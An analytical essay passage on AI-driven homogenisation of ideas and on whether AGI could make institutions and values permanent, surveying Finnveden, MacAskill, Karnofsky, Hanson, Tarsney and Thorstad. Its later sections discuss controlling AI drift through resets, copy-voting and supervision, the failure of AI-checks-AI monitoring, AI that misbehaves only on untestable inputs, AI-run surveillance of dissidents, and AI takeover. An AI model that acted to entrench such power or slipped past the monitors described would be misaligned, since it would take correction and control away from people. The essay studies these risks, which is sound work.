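A style that AI spreads can also go out of fashion. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million scientific papers from 2015 to 2025. The word "delve", which ChatGPT was well known for using often, was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. Bekkerman and colleagues think developers changed their models and writers learned to avoid the word. But 796 other words became more common after 2022 without such a reversal.

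There is less evidence about opinions. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which AI swayed people's views or made them less varied, but note that most earlier studies looked only at how AI affected people, not at what later models learned from those people.

### Whether science is narrowing

Science is a useful test because researchers both use AI and write much of the text that models learn from. According to *The second half of harness design* (2026), an analysis of about 41.3 million papers found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) adds that AI-assisted work moves toward areas with the most data. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found similar clustering. In most fields, the five most popular topics had a share about 20 percentage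 points higher among papers that used AI than among papers that didn't.

These comparisons don't show that AI caused the clustering, since scientists may use AI because they already work on popular topics with plenty of data. Bekkerman and colleagues tracked whole disciplines over time and found that topic diversity hardly changed in mathematics and physics. It fell in computer science, but the fall began well before chatbots and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. Biomedical papers appeared to become much more alike after 2022, mostly because journals had added standard passages about licences and authors' roles. Most of the apparent loss of diversity disappeared when the researchers filtered out 105 stock phrases.

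*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) reports that papers became narrower between 2010 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release, as the topics within a single paper became more closely related. Larger teams explain part of this trend. Anyone who began measuring in 2022 might wrongly blame chatbots for all of it.

### After the AI is gone

If people's ideas became varied again as soon as they stopped using AI, the uniformity would depend on continued use. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When ChatGPT is gone* with 61 students, about half of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks five days in a row. The ChatGPT users' ideas were more creative than the other students' during those days, but the advantage disappeared when they lost access.

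The similarity lasted longer. Before the experiment, the two groups' answers scored 0.35 and 0.36 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. A month afterwards, with nobody using ChatGPT, the former users scored 0.39 and the others 0.33. This looks a little like hysteresis, since restoring the old conditions didn't restore the old variety. But the follow-up used a single task, listing uses for a sponge, and with about thirty people in each group, a few unusual answers could shift the scores.

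A larger trial found less cause for concern. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed some of them to use AI. Those students' essays were no more alike than the others', although a detector attributed much more of their text to AI. A week later everyone wrote another essay without AI, and the detector no longer found a difference between the groups. The students who had used AI kept some of the benefit, scoring 3.9 percentage points higher on a test.

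The two results can both be right. Liu's students used ChatGPT for five days to come up with ideas, while the undergraduates had one session of up to 35 minutes and most often used AI to explain concepts. De Rooij and Biskjaer's review also found signs that uniformity outlasts the use of AI, but Dolan reports that only a few studies had tested this.

A user's habit that lasts a month may still be slowly fading, and it would last just as long if no model ever learned from it. The lock-in hypothesis also requires users to influence models, so that more uniform users produce more uniform models, which then make users more uniform still. If this happens, models should become more uniform from one generation to the next. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) notes, however, that earlier studies were all snapshots of particular models, and that more capable models might give more varied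 answers.

To test this feedback directly, researchers would train one series of models on text from people who use them and a matching series on text from people who don't, then compare how both groups' beliefs respond to new evidence. Qiu and colleagues suggest starting with something cheaper, a browser extension that randomly alters the chatbot answers people see. Researchers could use it to measure how AI changes its users, but only developers could easily trace those changes into the next model.

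## Whether advanced AI could make institutions permanent

No government has ever made its laws or values permanent. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that a group that controlled the world could use AGI to do so, by building an institution that pursued almost any goal the group chose. The paper claims only that this would be feasible, and says little about how likely anyone is to do it.

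### Preserving a goal

A written constitution can last for centuries, but its drafters can't explain how it applies to situations they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest also storing a mind, either a digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AGI that had discussed the institution's goal at length with the founders. Whenever a new dilemma arose, the institution would start a fresh copy, describe the situation and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

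Computers can also preserve such a mind exactly. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of every piece of data and regularly resets all three to the majority value. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it is wrong about once in a hundred million. Error correction is a restoring force because, as in the market of followers, a small minority tends to disappear.

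One earthquake could destroy all the copies in a building, so the institution would also spread them around the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then wipe them all out.

### Carrying it out

Every past ruler has depended on people with ambitions of their own. AGI systems could do all of an institution's work instead, provided they shared its goal. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that, but Finnveden and colleagues think a permanent institution would only need to solve an easier version of the problem, because human-level systems would be enough. An institution that already ruled the world could also ban competing AI, so it could run slow and expensive safety checks without falling behind.

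But a system that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns may change its values. Error correction can't prevent this, since the computer has made no error. Instead, an institution could reset its systems often to a state it had already tested. It could also use copies that had learned little to supervise copies that had learned a lot, and put important decisions to a vote among copies that had heard the arguments in different orders.

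Voting works well against random drift. If each of eleven copies independently has a 10% chance of drifting toward the same wrong answer, a majority will do so only about 0.03% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that some new argument persuades all of them, the risk is still 10% however many copies vote. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly warns that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both systems have the same blind spots. It says that institutions have to maintain good behaviour in AI continually, and that this behaviour decays if their oversight fails to keep up.

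A very cautious institution could keep its systems away from any argument that made the copies disagree. Finnveden and colleagues point out that it could go further and halt all progress in philosophy, or even in technology. This would preserve even an incoherent set of values, because nobody would ever examine them. But if careful moral reflection always leads to the same conclusions, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep their original values, which limits the claim that many different values could last.

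Tests would also miss some dangers. An AI might behave badly only when given an input its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the AI more closely whenever its inputs are new, and using tools to read its internal computations. They consider this part of their argument less certain than the rest because they can't identify and exclude every source of drift.

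AI systems may also help design their own successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that steering one system is already difficult, and that making its behaviour last through many generations would presumably be harder. Doing so would probably also make the systems less corrigible, since people could no longer change their goals.

### Removing the causes of change

Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why governments have failed to last, and suggest how each could disappear.

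| Cause of change | Example | How it might end |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | One government or alliance controls the world |
| Ageing and death | Successors changed the ideology of communist parties in the Soviet Union and China | Rulers stop ageing, or AGI systems govern |
| New technology that favours new values | Printing helped Protestantism spread | Nothing important is left to invent, or one group is too strong for inventions to threaten it |
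| Rebellion | An army stages a coup or refuses to stop one | Loyal AGI systems replace soldiers and police |

Removing one or two of these four causes would make much less difference than removing all of them. If each cause brought down 1% of governments a year, the average government would last about 25 years. Removing three of them would extend that to only about 100 years. To last a million years on average, a government would need a total annual risk of about one in a million. One analysis that Finnveden and colleagues cite found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, presumably because something else would soon end most dictatorships.

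Natural disasters seem to be a small threat. Asteroids and volcanoes endanger civilisation mainly because dust could block sunlight and kill crops, but AGI systems could run on nuclear power.

People who opposed the institution would be more dangerous, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that the institution could assign an AGI to watch each of them. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for constant surveillance of one person. The price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade, and two more decades at that rate would bring the cost to about $2,400 a year. Much less surveillance might be enough, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for space without permission.

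### Designed successors and borders that hold

*Persistent Path-Dependence* accepts this argument and adds several other ways for values to last. Most future minds will be AIs, so people will probably design them, and people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who could design the population to approve of the regime wouldn't need surveillance.

Values could also stop changing without a dictator. MacAskill mentions a saying, based on the physicist Max Planck's views, that science advances one funeral at a time as new generations replace old ones. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop once each generation can give the next its own moral views. People might also alter their own minds, for example by choosing to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep obeying. They would then have a reason to reject any change to that preference.

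*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) says that two countries could also have AI enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both came to regret it.

If defending territory becomes much easier than conquering it, a condition called *defence-dominance*, several powers could each keep their territory permanently without any one of them ruling the whole world. MacAskill thinks defence-dominance is more likely than not for star systems. An attacker would have to cross many light-years in view of the defenders, who could surround themselves with dust that would destroy any fast-moving ship. Whoever settled each system first might then keep it forever. But new ideas could still spread across borders, so MacAskill doesn't count defence-dominance alone as lock-in.

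He estimates that the expected variance in the future's value, meaning how widely its possible values are spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This doesn't imply that anything will become permanent this century, because the variance can fall that much without the outcome being settled. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with equal probability. The variance would fall by a third on average if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling which it will be, and otherwise changed nothing. It would also fall by about a third if events were certain to move the chance of an excellent future from 50% to either 79% or 21%.

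The estimate is a judgement, and it depends heavily on AGI arriving soon. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a forum post from August 2025, MacAskill put the chance of an "intelligence explosion" beginning within ten years at more than one in three. He uses the term for a period in which AI improves very rapidly, partly by speeding up AI research.

### Lock-in escape velocity

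A government could start without the technology for permanent rule and extend its hold on power in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to keep power for 10 years and uses that time to secure another 20, then uses those 20 to secure 40 more, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine extended their lives faster than they aged.

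Whether the government would last forever depends on how quickly the risk falls. If every stage carries a 10% risk of losing power, the chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, is 35%. After twenty stages, or about 10.5 million years, it is 12%, and it keeps falling toward zero. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance of survival never drops below about 81%, just as when the risk of extinction halved every century.

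MacAskill states the general condition in a footnote. The risks must add up to a finite total over all future time. A constant 10% risk per stage doesn't meet this condition, because the total grows by 10% at every stage. Even a falling risk may not meet it. If each stage's risk is 10% divided by the stage's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the total still grows without limit. The government would be certain to fall eventually, though it would have about a 69% chance of surviving the first twenty stages.

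Most of the argument requires far less than lasting forever. A government with a steady 10% risk of ending each decade would have practically no chance of lasting 10,000 years, so a 12% chance of lasting 10 million is remarkable. If the risk is instead 10% per stage, the government's expected lifespan is infinite, because each stage is twice as long as the last and only 10% less likely to be completed. Its rule would be a persistent state by Greaves and MacAskill's definition, even though it would be certain to end.

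The doubling is harder to justify. If 10 years in power secured only another 8, then 6.4, and so on, the government would last at most 50 years in total. Many rulers have held power for a decade without making their rule permanent, so the argument needs a reason why each period in power would secure a longer one. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed to build stable AGI would accumulate over time, and that an institution would have to pay some of the largest costs only once, such as the cost of building a system to vet AI.

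MacAskill uses the US Constitution as a historical example because it has preserved some of its framers' liberal values for more than two centuries. He thinks they could last far longer if the United States developed superintelligence first and built those values into AGI-run institutions. But the US Constitution has been unusually successful, and a fair test would also include all the founders whose plans failed.

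The same process could help keep the future open. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that the leading AI country could pause development for a month. Its leaders might decide during that month that they needed another, and eventually extend the pause for as long as they needed to think. A month is much easier to agree on than a decade. But each extension would give rivals more time to catch up, so the risk might rise each time.

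### Rivals and constant change

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky describes lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He agrees that technology could remove most causes of change, including death, natural disasters and governments' inability to control everything that happens. But he sees less reason to think it would end competition between societies, because even a government with complete control at home could face an attack from abroad.

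Competition wouldn't necessarily keep the future open. Karnofsky describes one possible outcome in which the most ambitious and aggressive digital minds take over most of the galaxy, much like Carlsmith's locusts. That outcome would be predictable, and competition would draw the world toward it from many starting points, so it would be closer to an attractor than to a constitution that prevailed by chance. The world might also remain unpredictable, but Karnofsky thinks people might have to act deliberately to keep it that way. Doing so would make one feature of society permanent so that the rest could change.

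The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he argues that lasting values would require one power to take over everywhere and impose its will, which he thinks could happen only if a single AI improved itself extremely fast. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

Aliens might eventually end a lock-in, but it would still matter enormously if it lasted a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues list aliens as the main exception to their argument, and they expect first contact to be billions of years away.

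Hanson's doubt about a takeover is more serious. MacAskill replies that even a small lead could become decisive during an intelligence explosion. So far, however, no AI developer has pulled away from the others. Defence-dominance and enforceable treaties are stronger replies, since they don't require a single winner. But rivals would have to agree on a treaty or divide up territory before one of them attacked, and each would have to trust that the other's AI systems would obey.

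History's constant change is another reason to doubt that AI could make institutions permanent. *Persistent Path-Dependence* responds by comparing society to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. Friction slows the ball, so the comparison works only if something also slows social change. A reader's comment on MacAskill's forum post suggests that if new technology, economic growth and population change cause most changes in values, then values should change more slowly once those processes slow down.

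This seems plausible, but nothing would bring society's values back after a disturbance. They would stay where the disturbance left them, as x does under the rule dx/dt = 0, rather than being restored like data protected by error correction.

### Events that cancel a choice

Establishing a lasting institution today would make no long-run difference if the same institution would have appeared later anyway. The philosopher Christian Tarsney includes this possibility in his model of humanity's long-term influence in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. In the model, later events can destroy the state that people were trying to create, or bring it about even if they failed. After either kind of event, it no longer matters whether they originally succeeded.

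Suppose the world can have either a democratic or a dictatorial government, and each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year of turning into the other. After 10,000 years, a world that started as a democracy is only about 14 percentage points more likely to be a democracy than one that started as a dictatorship. Now suppose that dictatorships last forever, while democracies still fall at the same rate. A world that started as a democracy then has about a 37% chance of still being one after 10,000 years, but it eventually becomes a dictatorship too. Starting as a democracy only delays this. For the early choice to have a permanent effect, both kinds of government must be able to last forever.

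In a 2019 draft, Tarsney calls the possibility that influence fades in this way "Weak Attractors". The name fits cases where shocks keep knocking society out of whatever state it is in. In the permanent dictatorship example, influence fades for the opposite reason. One end state is so strong that every starting point leads to it.

The final version of Tarsney's paper compares spending $1 million on preventing human extinction with spending it on public health. On cautious assumptions, if humanity settles space, preventing extinction does more expected good only when events that would cancel its effect happen less than about once every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, those events must be rarer than about once every 83 million years. This second threshold becomes about once every 170 years if the money reduces the risk 5,000 times as much and the future holds 100 times as much value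 per year. Because the result depends so much on uncertain numbers, the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for settling the question.

Tarsney assumes that cancelling events occur at a constant rate. MacAskill's escape velocity would make this assumption false. Tarsney chose it partly because it is simple and unfavourable to long-term projects. But he also points out that people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the dangers that worry us now, so new ones might keep appearing.

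Uncertainty about the rate of cancelling events also has a large influence on the expected long-run effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that these events happen once every thousand years on average, and a 10% chance that they happen once every 10 million years. After 10,000 years, about 10% of the expected effect remains, nearly all of it from the less likely case. So someone could think permanent institutions are unlikely and still believe that most of humanity's long-run influence depends on them.

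### Whether anyone could aim it

In *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad doubts that many present decisions have large and predictable effects on the distant future. His evidence includes the recovery of bombed areas in Japan and Vietnam. Some studies have found more lasting effects, such as the plough's influence on how men and women divide work, but he cites Kelly's criticism of such findings.

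These studies are decent evidence that effects usually fade under ordinary conditions. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because every society in them had leaders who died and soldiers who could rebel. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could change both conditions.

Thorstad's other main objection, which would apply even if AGI made institutions permanent, is that good and bad effects may be about equally likely and so largely cancel out when people decide what to do. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government, but might equally kill the founder's main opponent. It is still hard to say whether Rome's destruction of Carthage was good or bad for people alive today. The same could be true of efforts to influence AI. Thorstad notes that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, put at least $30 million into OpenAI to steer it toward safety.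 They were no longer on its board after a dispute in late 2023, and the money may have helped the company build dangerous systems.

Thorstad accepts that some efforts avoid these problems, such as the search for dangerous asteroids. By his account, astronomers have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, for $70 million. They can predict asteroids' paths well, and if the search helps prevent extinction, the benefit could last a very long time. However, human extinction may not end civilisation permanently. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually.

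A choice can therefore have permanent effects without giving anyone useful control over the future. For example, a country that helped an ally win the race to AGI might make liberal values permanent, or it might give a future authoritarian leader of that ally the means to rule forever.

### Whether anything draws the world in

An institution like the one Finnveden and colleagues describe would be stable in a stronger sense than an empty planet. It would repair damaged data, reset AI systems that had drifted and stop rebellions, so it would have a basin of attraction, meaning that it would return to its earlier state after a small enough disturbance. A global computer attack, an argument that persuaded every copy of the AI, or an alien invasion might be large enough to push it out of that basin.

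But the present world is probably outside the basin of attraction of any particular institution of this kind. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have already agreed to set up the institution, and explain how it could then last. Their argument shows that whoever won a struggle for power could keep it, whatever their values, but not that any particular values were likely to win. MacAskill says that lock-in could be modelled either as an attracting point or as an "absorbing state", which a system never leaves once it enters but which need not pull it in.

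Some pressures may still favor a permanent order of some kind. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AGI could speed up wars and political upheavals so much that human leaders would need far more stable institutions just to keep power, or stay alive, for a normal lifetime. A richer society could also afford more stability. And people who would rather leave the future open might try to lock in their own values for fear that someone worse would do it first.

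Permanent institutions also face obstacles. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want an institution they couldn't alter if they changed their minds, and they expect agreement between rival powers to be a much bigger obstacle than cost. Voters and legislatures could also insist on keeping the power to amend any rules that AI enforces.

If the pull toward permanence is strong, AI futures could converge on lasting institutions without converging on the same values. For example, either the United States or China might build a lasting world order after winning a race to AGI, but the two possible orders could be very different. Who won would matter much less if the winner left people free to keep thinking and moral reflection led them to similar views, though Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would do this.
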